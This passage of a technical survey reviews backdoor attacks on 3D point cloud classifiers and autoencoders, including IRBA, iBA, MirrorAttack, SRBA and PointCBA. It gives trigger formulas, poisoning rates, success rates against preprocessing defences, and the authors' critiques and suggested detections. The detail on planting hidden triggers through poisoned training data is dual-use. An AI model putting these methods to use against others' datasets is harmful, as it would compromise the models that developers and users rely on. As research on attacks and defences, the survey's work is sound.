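A plain turn has one setting, its angle, and augmentation only needs to cover that. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a trigger with many settings would be harder to cover by chance. Their attack, IRBA, bends each object with a weighted local transformation, a method that other researchers had proposed for augmenting training data. It has three steps:

1. Choose *W* anchor points on the object by farthest-point sampling. The first anchor is random, and each later one is the point farthest from those already chosen, which spreads the anchors over the object.
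2. For each anchor, make a copy of the cloud that is turned by an angle *α* about each of the three axes in turn and enlarged *s* times, with the anchor staying fixed.
3. Blend the copies into one cloud, giving each point's nearest anchors the most weight.

For a point *x* and anchors *a<sub>j</sub>*, the new position is

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}K(x,a_j)\,\big[\,sR(x-a_j)+a_j\,\big]}{\sum_{j=1}^{W}K(x,a_j)},\qquad K(x,a)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-a\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

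*R* is the combined rotation, and the bandwidth *h* sets how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance. The main experiments use 16 anchors, *α* = 5°, *s* = 5 and *h* = 0.5.

For example, suppose a point is at (0.3, 0, 0) and two anchors are at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), with the same *α*, *s* and *h*. The point moves to (1.49, 0.14, −0.12) in the first anchor's copy and to (−2.47, −0.33, 0.28) in the second's. The weights are exp(−0.18) = 0.835 and exp(−0.98) = 0.375, or 69% and 31% of the total. Blending the two positions gives (0.26, −0.005, 0.004), which is close to the starting point even though both copies moved the point far away.

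The blend also pushes the anchors apart, from a distance of 1 to about 1.95. Once the cloud is scaled back so that the anchors are again 1 apart, the point sits about 0.38 of the way between them, up from 0.30. A point that started at 0.10 moves to about 0.16, and one at 0.50 stays in the middle. The line between the anchors also tilts by about 4°. Gao and colleagues report very small changes in shape, which implies that they scaled their enlarged clouds back in a similar way.

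The formula has a simpler form, because *R* and *s* are the same for every anchor:

$$\hat{x}=\bar{a}(x)+sR\big(x-\bar{a}(x)\big)$$

Here *ā*(*x*) is the weighted average of the anchors for point *x*. Each point rotates around this centre and moves away from it, and the object bends only because the centre differs from point to point. With a very large *h*, all points would share one centre, and after rescaling the trigger would be a plain rotation of about 9° around a slanted axis. With a very small *h*, each point's centre would be its nearest anchor, and the object would break into pieces.

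Gao and colleagues' experiments with different settings fit this account. A larger *h* lowered both the attack's success rate and the change in shape, while fewer anchors raised both. The success rate was 90% even with *α* = 2° and *s* = 2.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm chooses new anchors for every object from a random starting point, although they sometimes describe the anchors as fixed. The attacker fixes only the number of anchors, the rotation, the scale and the bandwidth. Two runs on the same chair can therefore bend it differently, so the network has to learn what these bends have in common.

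### How IRBA holds up under preprocessing

The attacker poisons 10% of the whole training set, twice the share in *PointBA*, and gives the bent objects the target label. The table shows the success rate without preprocessing, followed by the rate when the victim's training includes SOR and random rotations of up to 20° about the vertical axis.

| Classifier | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
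|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.0% → 90.6% | 93.2% → 83.7% | 99.2% → 98.8% |
| PointNet++ | 98.1% → 96.6% | 95.7% → 90.2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| DGCNN | 98.6% → 92.5% | 94.0% → 85.1% | 98.4% → 97.0% |
| PointCNN | 90.5% → 73.3% | 94.6% → 84.2% | 95.6% → 83.8% |

Without preprocessing, every attack success rate was above 90%. With the same preprocessing, a trigger that rotated the point cloud 10° about the vertical axis succeeded between 4% and 15% of the time. Without preprocessing, the poisoned models' accuracy on clean data was on average 1.3 percentage points lower than that of unpoisoned models. The largest drop was 3.0 points, for PointCNN on ModelNet40.

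The paper does not report testing the bent objects on a model trained without poison, but another of its experiments partly makes up for this. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the same kind of bending succeeded 98.7%, 98.8% and 99.6% of the time for three different target classes. A clean model could not assign the same objects to three different classes, so the poisoning must account for nearly all of the effect.

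The comparison with the plain turn is not entirely fair. Random turns about the vertical axis cover the 10° trigger but never tilt the object, as IRBA does. Part of IRBA's advantage may therefore come from its choice of axes, and a plain tilt would share that part. Gao and colleagues didn't include a tilted version of the rotation attack.

Their next experiment bears on this question. They added preprocessing steps one at a time while training PointNet++ on ModelNet10, keeping all the earlier steps in place:

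| Step added | 10° turn | IRBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| SOR | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Turn of up to 20° about the vertical axis | 8.4% | 96.6% |
| Turns of up to 360° about all three axes | 13.7% | 72.4% |
| Scaling by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.5% | 63.1% |
| Shift by up to 0.1 | 9.9% | 60.4% |
| Deletion of up to 20% of points | 10.3% | 52.1% |
| Random jitter of each point | 9.1% | 47.5% |

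IRBA's largest loss, 24 percentage points, came with rotations about all three axes, the first step that covers its tilt. The remaining 72.4% suggests that the network had also learned to recognise the bending, since a rotation cannot reproduce it. The steps are applied in a fixed order, so the later rows don't show each step's effect alone.

The final rate of 47.5% is still far above the 9.1% for the plain rotation, some of which probably comes from the false labels alone, as with the ball under SOR. Still, halving the success rate with mostly routine steps is useful for a victim. With all seven steps, the clean accuracy of the IRBA-poisoned model was 90.7%, compared with 93.2% with none.

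Two further tests made less difference. Random subsampling left IRBA at 96.7%, and DUP-Net left it at 98.3%. Neither step reverses a smooth bend.

### A defender who knows the method

Gao and colleagues also tested a victim who knows how IRBA works but not which settings the attacker chose. This victim augments the training data by bending objects at random with the same method and keeping their labels. If the victim averages the copies without the distance weights, the attack's success rate stays between 89.2% and 98.1%. With the weights, it falls to between 55.4% and 90.9%.

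Augmentation again worked better with a wider range. When the victim sampled angles from −5° to 5° and scales from 1 to 5, IRBA's own settings were at the edge of the range, and the attack's success rate was between 81.3% and 90.9%. Doubling both limits put IRBA's settings well inside the range and lowered the success rate to between 55.4% and 79.8%. Similarly, augmentation against plain rotations only worked once its range extended past the trigger's angle.

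The number of anchors fits the pattern less well. The success rate was lowest, at 55.4%, when the victim used one to eight anchors, although the attacker used 16. Evidently, the attack can work without the victim's settings all exactly matching the attacker's.

This defence barely reduces clean accuracy, which was 92.8% in the 55.4% case, only 0.4 percentage points below that of the undefended model. A developer might use it without intending to defend against backdoors, because it was originally a method for improving accuracy. IRBA's success rate can also fall below 55.4%, since the seven steps above reduced it to 47.5%. Gao and colleagues don't report combining those steps with this defence.

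### Is the bending imperceptible?

To support the word "imperceptible" in their title, Gao and colleagues showed 20 participants a mix of clean and poisoned samples. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that someone had modified some of the samples. The researchers also measured the Chamfer distance between clean and altered clouds. Lower values on both measures are better for the attacker.

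| Dataset | Score, 10° turn | Score, IRBA | Chamfer × 100, 10° turn | Chamfer × 100, IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| ModelNet40 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| ShapeNetPart | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Both attacks are much harder to notice than the ball, which scored 4.8 or 4.9 on every dataset. But IRBA doesn't clearly improve on a plain rotation. Its Chamfer distance is about four times as large on both ModelNet datasets, and the participants found it more suspicious on ModelNet40.

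On ModelNet10, participants found IRBA less suspicious despite its larger Chamfer distance. Chamfer distance tends to understate the change from a rotation, because points that slide along a surface stay close to some original point. But people may easily notice one chair facing a different way from the rest.

The study is also small, and Gao and colleagues report no score for sets of only clean samples. Participants who expect tampering might give such a set a 2 as well, so we can't tell whether a score of 2.2 means that the tampering went unnoticed or that it raised slight suspicion.

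The false labels are probably a bigger risk to the attacker than the bending, since at a 10% poisoning rate ModelNet40 would contain about 980 objects wrongly labelled "toilet". The attack's success rate rose until the poisoning rate reached about 8%, so poisoning fewer objects than that would weaken the attack.

IRBA would also be harder to use in the physical world than rotation, because an attacker cannot easily deform a real car or pedestrian. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could 3D-print a deformed object or feed false signals to a lidar, but they tested neither.

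### Deformations that a network learns

The attacker sets IRBA's angle, scale and bandwidth by hand. *MirrorAttack* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) instead produces the deformation with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean clouds. The reconstruction always has small errors, which serve as the trigger. The attacker replaces a few training samples with their reconstructions, gives them the target label and later passes test objects through the same autoencoder.

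Training the autoencoder to rebuild objects accurately also keeps the trigger small, so the attacker doesn't have to adjust its visibility by hand. Bian and colleagues add a way to weaken the change. They describe the original and rebuilt shapes with spherical harmonics, a set of standard wave patterns on a sphere, and use these to create shapes in between. They can't simply average the two clouds because the rebuilt points don't correspond to particular original points.

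Bian and colleagues claim that their attack succeeds more often than earlier ones under a range of preprocessing steps. Their pictures show that the autoencoder leaves a distinctive overall pattern in the rebuilt clouds, so the victim model may be learning how the points are arranged as well as how the object's shape has changed. *iBA* uses the same kind of trigger, and the two papers probably describe versions of one method.

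Bian and colleagues also discuss 3TPS, which uses a trainable deformation. The deformation is a thin-plate spline, which moves a few control points and smoothly bends the space between them. According to them, the 3TPS attacker may control the victim's model or even its training, so the attack suits someone who supplies a finished model, whereas IRBA and MirrorAttack only require control of the training data.

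In 2026, Yang and colleagues used IRBA's trigger, with its original settings and a 10% poisoning rate, to attack autoencoders rather than classifiers. They aimed to make the autoencoders rebuild any triggered object as a chosen target shape. IRBA's trigger was the least effective of three. On ShapeNetPart, with ordinary poisoning, the average Chamfer distance from the target was 0.0221 for IRBA, 0.0047 for iBA and 0.0016 for the ball.

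The 2026 paper's examples also show the output moving from the original shape towards the target as the number of anchors falls from 16 to 12 and the bending grows stronger. This agrees with the earlier finding that fewer anchors make IRBA more effective, but it is not an independent check, because IRBA's first author, Kuofeng Gao, also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The examples do not test IRBA's success rates on classifiers.

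## Triggers computed for each sample or carried by non-coordinate features

MirrorAttack replaces an object with an autoencoder's slightly imperfect copy of it. *iBA*, by the same three researchers, develops the idea further and also tests which reconstruction errors a classifier can learn as a trigger. Other attacks compute the change from the object's frequency components or its surface, or keep its shape and alter extra values stored with each point.

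### Reconstruction errors as a trigger

The autoencoder in iBA compresses an object's 1,024 points into 512 numbers. It then uses those numbers to fold a flat sheet of 32 × 32 points into the object's shape in two stages. A folded sheet can't match every detail, so the copies have a grid-like texture and some distortion, and thin parts such as chair legs are reproduced poorly. These errors are the trigger, and they differ from object to object.

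The attacker uses the copies as in MirrorAttack, here replacing 2% of the whole training set with them.

The autoencoder learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{AE}=\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\lambda_1\,d_{CD}(X,\hat X)+\lambda_2\,d_{SWD}(X,\hat X)\big]$$

where *X̂* is the copy of object *X*, *d<sub>CD</sub>* is the Chamfer distance and *d<sub>SWD</sub>* is the sliced Wasserstein distance. The weights are 1 and 0.001. Chamfer distance lets many points share one nearest neighbour, so a copy with its points bunched together can still score well. Wasserstein distance pairs the points one to one and measures how far they would have to move. The sliced version projects both clouds onto many lines, which makes the pairing easy to compute.

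Suppose an object has four points on a line, at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the copy has them at 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. One point has crossed almost the whole object, but the Chamfer distance is only 0.0125. Pairing the points in order gives gaps of 0, 0.8, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.85.

The loss contains no classifier, so the attacker needs neither the victim's architecture nor a surrogate model. They need clean objects to train on, write access to the dataset and control over the labels, which best fits a dataset publisher. They must also keep the trained autoencoder, because it generates the trigger. At test time, they must replace every point of the input or build a physical copy of the distorted object.

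The table gives the attack success rates reported in *iBA*. PCT is a classifier based on the transformer, a network design that relates every point to every other.

| Classifier | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 81.3% | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| PointNet++ | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| DGCNN | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| PCT | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| PointCNN | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

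Clean accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points below that of the same classifier trained without poison. The attack had a higher success rate than IRBA in 13 of the 15 combinations, often by 15 points or more. Part of that gap comes from the poisoning rate, since IRBA needs a rate of about 8% to be fully effective. At 2%, IRBA's success rate on DGCNN was only about 82% for both ModelNet datasets.

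In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) retested MirrorAttack with 5% of the training set poisoned and found it least effective against PointNet. Its success rate against PointNet was 64.8% on ModelNet40 and 68.6% on ModelNet10, compared with at least 93.7% against every other classifier they tried.

Experiments with other versions of the autoencoder suggest that this is because PointNet's features miss fine errors that the other networks detect. On ModelNet10, removing the Wasserstein term lowered the success rate on PointNet from 81.3% to 72.6%, while removing the Chamfer term raised it to 98.0% but made the copies less faithful. A more accurate autoencoder, based on diffusion, halved the Chamfer distance and cut the success rate on PointNet to 4.3%, but it still fooled PointNet++ 94.3% of the time and DGCNN 97.9%.

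*iBA* reports the clean models' accuracy but doesn't test triggered objects on a clean model. Bian and colleagues also tried three other target classes per dataset on DGCNN, and the success rate was at least 99.1% each time. The autoencoder's training doesn't involve the target class, so it produces the same copy of a given object whichever class the attacker picks. As with IRBA, the poisoned training data must therefore account for nearly all of the attack's success.

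### How far the copies are from the originals

The average Chamfer distance, multiplied by 100, was 0.20 on both ModelNet datasets and 0.13 on ShapeNetPart. It was between 0.12 and 0.14 for a 10° rotation and between 0.41 and 0.47 for IRBA.

The gap between iBA and IRBA is less certain on ShapeNetPart. Gao and colleagues reported 0.12 for IRBA, which would put it level with iBA, but *iBA* gives IRBA 0.41. A difference in scale is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the two papers give identical values for the 10° rotation on all three datasets.

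iBA also barely improves on IRBA in the Hausdorff distance, which records the worst-placed point instead of the average. The values are 0.13 to 0.14 for iBA and 0.14 for IRBA. Bian and colleagues rely on such distances and on pictures, and didn't ask people to pick out the copies.

The attacker can weaken the trigger by blending the copy with the original. The attack still worked well on PointNet++ and DGCNN with the trigger at 40% of full strength.

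### Preprocessing and re-scanning

Bian and colleagues tested preprocessing steps one at a time against iBA, using DGCNN on ModelNet10. Rotation, scaling, shifting, random deletion, jitter and outlier removal each left the attack's success rate between 98.9% and 100%. DUP-Net reduced it to 89.7%, and a filter that removes fine detail to 88.3%.

Several of these steps were mild. The rotations were by 10°, and scaling changed the size by at most 5%. The description of outlier removal must contain a mistake. As written, the filter deletes any point with fewer than 50 others within a distance of 0.1. If 1,024 points cover a sphere that fills the cube used there, only two or three others lie that close to any given point, so the filter would delete the whole object. Yet the model's clean accuracy was 92.7%.

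Ning and colleagues were harsher. They trained PointNet on KITTI, added one step at a time and kept all the earlier ones:

| Step added | IRBA | MirrorAttack | Clean accuracy with MirrorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Outlier removal | 70.8% | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Turn of up to 20° about one axis | 70.7% | 75.9% | 84.3% |
| Turns of up to 360° about all axes | 50.3% | 11.1% | 76.0% |
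| Scaling by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 75.3% |
| Shift by up to 0.1 | 46.6% | 12.9% | 78.5% |
| Deletion of up to 50% of points | 39.7% | 10.7% | 75.7% |
| Jitter | 21.6% | 3.8% | 74.2% |

Full rotation about all axes made MirrorAttack almost completely ineffective. It also lowered the victim classifier's accuracy by about eight points, so a developer might not use it. The two sets of results differ in classifier and dataset as well as in the size of the rotations, and PointNet was already the hardest target. Still, iBA's near-perfect scores under mild rotations are little evidence of how it would perform under large ones.

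Bian and colleagues also simulated a physical attack by turning the copies into surfaces and sampling new points from them, as a scanner would. When the new points were spread evenly, like those from a handheld scanner, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1%. Resampling keeps the distorted shape but discards the original arrangement of points, so about a third of the attack's success depended on that arrangement.

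Sampling in ten horizontal layers, to imitate a vehicle's lidar, gave an attack success rate of 89.9%. That figure is hard to interpret because the model's clean accuracy on such scans was only 41.5%. The model may well have assigned some clean objects to the target class too, but *iBA* doesn't report how many.

### Frequency components

A sound can be written as a sum of low and high notes, and the shape of a point cloud as a sum of slow and fast variations over its surface. The graph Fourier transform computes this sum in four steps:

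1. Link each point to its *k* nearest neighbours.
2. Build the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for every linked pair of points and 0 elsewhere, and *D* lists on its diagonal how many links each point has.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *L*. Each is a pattern *u<sub>i</sub>* of *n* numbers, one per point, that satisfies *Lu<sub>i</sub>* = *λ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*. The number *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern's frequency, and it is small when linked points have similar values.
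4. Work out how much of each pattern the cloud contains.

With the patterns as the columns of a matrix *U*, the last step and its reverse are

$$\hat X=U^{\top}X,\qquad X=U\hat X$$

Suppose three points sit in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends. Before scaling to unit length, the patterns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with frequencies 0, 1 and 3. If the points' heights are 2, 3 and 7, they equal 4 times the first pattern, minus 2.5 times the second, plus 0.5 times the third. Increasing the first multiplier from 4 to 4.1 raises all three points by 0.1. Increasing the third from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ends by 0.1 and lowers the middle by 0.2, which makes the row rougher.

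*iBA* uses this transform, with ten neighbours per point, to compare triggers. Of the 1,024 patterns, the 32 with the lowest frequencies describe an object's outline, patterns 33 to 256 describe its local shape, and the rest describe fine detail and noise. IRBA and iBA both change a wide range of frequencies, but IRBA mostly affects the low ones and iBA the middle ones. The diffusion version shifts towards high frequencies, which is consistent with its failure on PointNet.

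Bian and colleagues say that the emphasis on middle frequencies explains iBA's "immunity" to DUP-Net and the detail filter. That word is too strong for their own results, in which the detail filter lowered iBA's attack success rate by 11 percentage points and IRBA's by fewer than five.

An attacker can also change the frequency components directly. *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2022) did this at test time to fool classifiers without any poisoning. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) used such a change as the trigger in a backdoor attack called IBAPC. Every object has its own links and therefore its own patterns, so the same change to the components moves the points of a chair and a lamp differently.

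IBAPC trains the trigger and the victim's classifier together by alternately updating the classifier and the function that inserts the trigger. The attacker must control the data, the labels and the whole training process, so only someone who supplies a finished model can carry out the attack. They need no surrogate because they train the victim's network themselves, but they must keep the trigger function and be able to alter the input's points at test time.

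Fan and colleagues claim the best stealth to date, judged by distance measures, human ratings and the change in frequency components, but only competitive effectiveness. According to *STONE*, IBAPC also extends to several target classes.

Because the training is joint, some of the attack's success could come from evasion rather than the backdoor, as with MorphNet. This makes testing the triggered samples on a clean model especially important, but even a test on a separately trained clean classifier could miss evasion that works only on the attacker's network.

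*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025), by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, presents SPBA, an attack that changes only parts of the object. SPBA divides the cloud into small patches, scores each by how sharply its surface curves, and uses the graph Fourier transform to change the frequency components of the most curved patches. Changes there are probably harder to notice, since a small bump stands out less on a carved table leg than on a flat tabletop. However, a trigger confined to a few patches may be easier to locate than one spread over the whole object.

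### Sliding points along the surface

The Affinity Backdoor Attack (ABA), which *STONE* describes briefly, moves points within the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface at a given point. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two perpendicular directions in that plane, a point *x* moves to

$$x'=x+a\,t_1+b\,t_2$$

for small numbers *a* and *b*. The point slides along the surface and barely leaves it. On a sphere of radius 0.5, for example, a slide of 0.02 takes the point only about 0.0004 off the surface. The object keeps its shape, and only the arrangement of its points changes.

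The attacker uses the similarity between classes, or affinity, to guide the generation of these slides. The idea is plausible, since turning a night stand into a dresser should take less change than turning it into an airplane. It also limits the attack, because the trigger works only for classes with a suitable affinity to the target. A success rate for ABA is therefore an average over favourable pairs and is not directly comparable with a rate over all classes.

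Shan and colleagues classify ABA as a dirty-label attack, so the attacker must control the labels as well as the samples. The attacker presumably also needs a surrogate or another model that compares shapes to measure the similarity between classes.

The attacker almost certainly needs digital access at test time. Bian and colleagues argue that moving points without altering the surface can't work in the physical world, because a new scan samples different points. Their handheld-scanner simulation supports this. Because ABA doesn't change the shape, it should lose more effectiveness than iBA did, and a clean-model control would probably show little evasion on networks that respond mainly to overall shape, though the latter is a guess until someone runs the control.

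### Shifting intensity or surface normals

All the triggers described so far change the positions of points. Some classifiers also read other values for each point, such as the reflected intensity recorded by a lidar or the surface normal (the direction that points straight out of the surface). Ning and colleagues put their trigger, SRBA, in these values and claim to be the first to do this in a backdoor attack. The paper dates from December 2024, and a journal version followed in 2026.

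The attacker selects *w* points spread over the object and adds the same shift *s* to the extra values of each:

$$(p_j,f_j)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(p_j,\ \mathcal{G}(f_j+s)\big)$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the point's position, which stays the same, and *f<sub>j</sub>* contains its non-coordinate features. The function 𝒢 keeps the shifted features valid. For example, if intensity ranges from 0 to 1 and the shift is 0.3, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.5, while 𝒢 caps a value of 0.9 at 1 after the shift. For normals, 𝒢 rescales the shifted vector to length 1.

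The attacker poisons 5% of the training set and relabels those samples as the target class. They must be able to read and alter part of the set, but don't need to know the victim's architecture. At test time, they need access to the recorded values.

### How the search picks the shift

A good shift is easy for the network to learn and as small as possible. Ning and colleagues combine the two aims in one score, where lower is better:

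$$O(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(g'_\theta(\hat X_i^{\,s}),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$$

The first part is the loss of a surrogate *g′* on objects that carry the shift, with *y<sub>t</sub>* as the target class. The second part is a weight *λ* times the size of the shift, measured as the sum of its absolute values. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, and a shift of size 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.10, while one of size 0.2 leaves a loss of 0.12. The larger shift scores 0.15 and the smaller one 0.14, so the smaller shift is better.

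Each score requires the attacker to poison a dataset with the candidate shift and train the surrogate on it for a few epochs, or passes through the data. The attacker can't follow a gradient from one shift to a better one, and trying thousands of shifts would be slow. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials:

1. Score a few random shifts.
2. Fit a statistical model, such as a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of every untried shift and how uncertain that prediction is.
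3. Choose the shift with the best prospect of improving on the lowest score so far, either because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is very uncertain.
4. Score it, update the model and repeat, then keep the best shift found.

The attacker probably doesn't need this search. Intensity is a single number per point, so a dozen evenly spaced trials would cover most of the range. In 50 runs with randomly chosen shifts, Ning and colleagues found that most of the shifts worked, and they say an attacker could pick one by hand.

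### Results on three datasets

The experiments used normals on ModelNet10 and ModelNet40 and intensity on KITTI. The victim models were the four classifiers from *PointBA* and two transformers. SRBA succeeded 98.4% to 99.5% of the time on KITTI, 98.9% to 100% on ModelNet10 and 94.4% to 99.1% on ModelNet40. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. A clean PointNet scored 86.7% on this KITTI task and 99.5% on the two-class version that Xiang and colleagues used, so this task was harder.

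In a harder version of the attack, the same shift triggers a different wrong label for each class. Success then ranged from 38.8%, for DGCNN on ModelNet40, to 90.8%. With 40 classes and 5% of the training set poisoned, the network has only about 12 poisoned examples per class to learn from.

Ning and colleagues report the accuracy of clean models but not how often those models assign triggered objects to the target class. The random shifts partly make up for this omission because they were not optimised to fool any model, so there is little reason to expect a clean classifier to assign most of the shifted objects to that class.

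SRBA's success rate stayed between 99.2% and 99.8% under the seven preprocessing steps that defeated MirrorAttack, because all seven change or delete points without altering the intensity of those that remain. A correct rotation, however, turns an object's normals along with its points, so a trigger that shifts the normals would point in a new direction each time. The KITTI results don't indicate how much this would weaken the attack, because the trigger there was in the intensity, which has no direction.

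### Where the attack fails, and what might catch it

SRBA cannot work on a model that reads only coordinates, such as the standard PointNet. A victim who suspects tampering can therefore block the attack by dropping the non-coordinate features, though the model loses any accuracy they added.

A trigger in the normals could be removed with less work, though Ning and colleagues don't test this. The victim can discard the supplied normals and compute new ones by fitting a small plane to each point's neighbours. The attack doesn't change the points' positions, so the new normals would contain no trace of the trigger. Comparing the two sets would also expose the poisoned samples, since a normal of (0, 0, 1) shifted by (0.5, 0, 0), for example, ends up tilted by about 27° from the true one.

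The victim cannot recompute intensity from the shape, but a histogram of the intensity values may reveal the attack. Values clipped at the upper limit accumulate there, and shifting only some of the points can split one peak into two. The victim could also compare each point's intensity with its neighbours', since the shifted points lie scattered among unshifted ones. A small shift on a surface with varied materials might pass all of these checks.

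SRBA's default shift is fairly large. Ning and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between clean and poisoned clouds, evidently including the extra values. On ModelNet10, the distance was 2.92 for SRBA, more than twice IRBA's 1.37. A smaller shift reduced SRBA's distance to 0.73, and the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. The attack is invisible in a picture that shows only the points' positions, but might be visible in one that colours them by intensity.

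They also tested a defender who adds random noise to the extra values during training. When the attacker had shifted between 200 and 800 points, the attack still succeeded 73% to 82% of the time on ModelNet10 and 83% to 84% on KITTI. When the attacker had shifted all 1,024 points, the rates fell to 39.3% and 32.9%.

The likely explanation is that the noise was one random shift applied to the whole cloud. Results varied widely across repeated runs at test time, whereas separate noise on each point would largely have averaged out. This augmentation could therefore make a clean cloud look like one in which every point has the same shift, but not like one in which only some points differ.

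The defence clearly works against one version of the attack, so Ning and colleagues' conclusion that it is ineffective is too sweeping. A defender could also extend it by shifting random subsets of points. The version it already works against is also the easiest to produce physically. Reflective paint like that used in *MOBA* could brighten a whole car, but brightening only hundreds of scattered points on it would be much harder.

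### Backdoors in reconstruction models

Backdoors behave differently in autoencoders than in classifiers. In DGCNN, Bian and colleagues found that triggered objects from every class clustered near real members of the target class. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined autoencoders backdoored to rebuild triggered objects as a chosen shape, and found that the internal codes of those objects still grouped by original class. This happened even with the ball trigger, which moved all the triggered objects to a separate region. When the researchers changed the training to push the poisoned codes towards a single bell-shaped distribution, the grouping weakened in most cases, and the rebuilt shapes came closer to the target for all three triggers on all three datasets. On ShapeNetPart, the average Chamfer distance from the target fell by more than a third for IRBA and by about half for iBA.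 Leftover information about the original shape therefore probably limits these backdoors, although the attacker needs control of the training process to suppress it.

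## Poisoning with and without false labels

Nearly every attack described so far relies on false labels. These attacks work well (the fixed ball in *PointBA* succeeded at least 97% of the time), but anyone who compares the objects with their labels can find the poisoned samples. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping the correct label on every altered sample, but this makes the backdoor much harder to plant.

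### Why false labels help so much

Suppose a classifier has to tell tables from chairs and has only two features to work with. The shape feature *s* is +1 for a table and −1 for a chair. The ball feature *b* is 1 if a ball is beside the object and 0 otherwise. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{table})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_s s+w_b b)}}$$

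Suppose training has so far produced *w<sub>s</sub>* = 4 and *w<sub>b</sub>* = 0, so the classifier gives an ordinary table a 98.2% probability of being a table. The attacker wants it to classify a chair with a ball as a table, which requires *w<sub>b</sub>* to be larger than *w<sub>s</sub>*.

For a sample labeled "table", a training step changes the shape weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)*s* and the ball weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)*b*. The factor 1 − *p* measures how wrong the classifier is about that sample.

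A dirty-label attacker adds chairs with balls and labels them "table". The classifier gives that label a probability *p* of only 1.8%, so 1 − *p* is 0.982. Each sample strongly raises the ball weight and lowers the shape weight, because the chair shape contradicts the label and only the ball can explain it.

A clean-label attacker adds balls to real tables. The classifier already gets these right, so 1 − *p* is 0.018, and each table raises the ball weight only about 1/55 as much as a falsely labeled example would. Each also raises the shape weight equally, while ordinary tables and chairs raise only the shape weight. If both weights start at zero, the ball weight can't overtake the shape weight however long training lasts, so the attack fails.

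The clean-label attacker therefore has to weaken the shape feature in the poisoned samples. If the altered tables have *s* = 0.5, the probability falls to 88.1% and the push on the ball weight becomes 6.6 times stronger. This push is now twice the push on the shape weight. With *s* = 0, only the ball explains the label, as with false labels.

Real networks have far more features than this model and don't follow it exactly. Li and colleagues put balls on half the tables in ModelNet10 without otherwise altering them, and the attack still succeeded 23.8% of the time on PointNet++. Some of those successes may be real tables. If a tenth of the test objects are tables, the success rate on the other objects is about 15%, which would still indicate a weak backdoor.

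### Is a tilted chair with a ball still clean?

A poisoned sample is clean-label if its label is correct, even if the sample itself looks odd. For example, an attacker might turn a chair by 25° and place a ball beside it. The changes are visible, especially the ball, but a person would still call the object a chair, so the sample is clean-label if it is labelled "chair".

A clean-label attack can pass a check of the labels, but a victim who looked at the points could still notice, for example, that half of the tables have a ball in the same corner.

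An alteration makes the label false only if it changes what the object is. A chair is still a chair after it is turned, but bending a bowl until it looks like a cup could make the label "bowl" false. An attack can also have clean labels and no trigger if the aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy.

Parsons and Li list IRBA and iBA as clean-label attacks, but both use false labels, because the attacker relabels the altered objects as the target class. The new label is false even when the change to the shape is subtle. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PointNCBW*, correctly class IRBA as an attack with false labels.

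### PointCBA: making the object a poor clue

PointCBA, the clean-label attack in *PointBA*, weakens the shape feature by rotating the object. It uses the internal features of a classifier trained on clean data, written *φ*(*X*) for an object *X*. Objects that the classifier treats alike have similar features. For each sample *X<sub>j</sub>* that the attacker wants to poison, the attack looks for the rotation that takes its features furthest from those of the rest of its class:

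$$\max_{\omega_j}\sum_{X_i\in P_t\setminus\{X_j\}} D\big(\phi(X_jA_{\omega_j}),\,\phi(X_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to a rotation of at most }25^\circ$$

*P<sub>t</sub>* is the set of all training samples of the target class, *A* is the rotation matrix for the angles *ω<sub>j</sub>*, and *D* is a distance between features. Li and colleagues call this feature disentanglement. The whole attack has five steps:

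1. Train a classifier on the clean data.
2. Pick half of the target class at random.
3. Find the best rotation for each picked sample by Bayesian optimisation, the search method that Ning and colleagues later used for SRBA.
4. Replace at most 5% of the turned object's points with the same sphere as in PointPBA-I, and keep the label.
5. Let the victim train a new network on the data, then add the sphere to test objects without turning them.

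The limit of 25° is a compromise. Larger rotations separated the features further but changed the object more.

The table gives the attack success rate, with the poisoned model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5% (88.9%) | 56.8% (84.6%) | 48.3% (97.7%) |
| PointNet++ | 53.8% (91.6%) | 66.0% (88.7%) | 48.6% (98.0%) |
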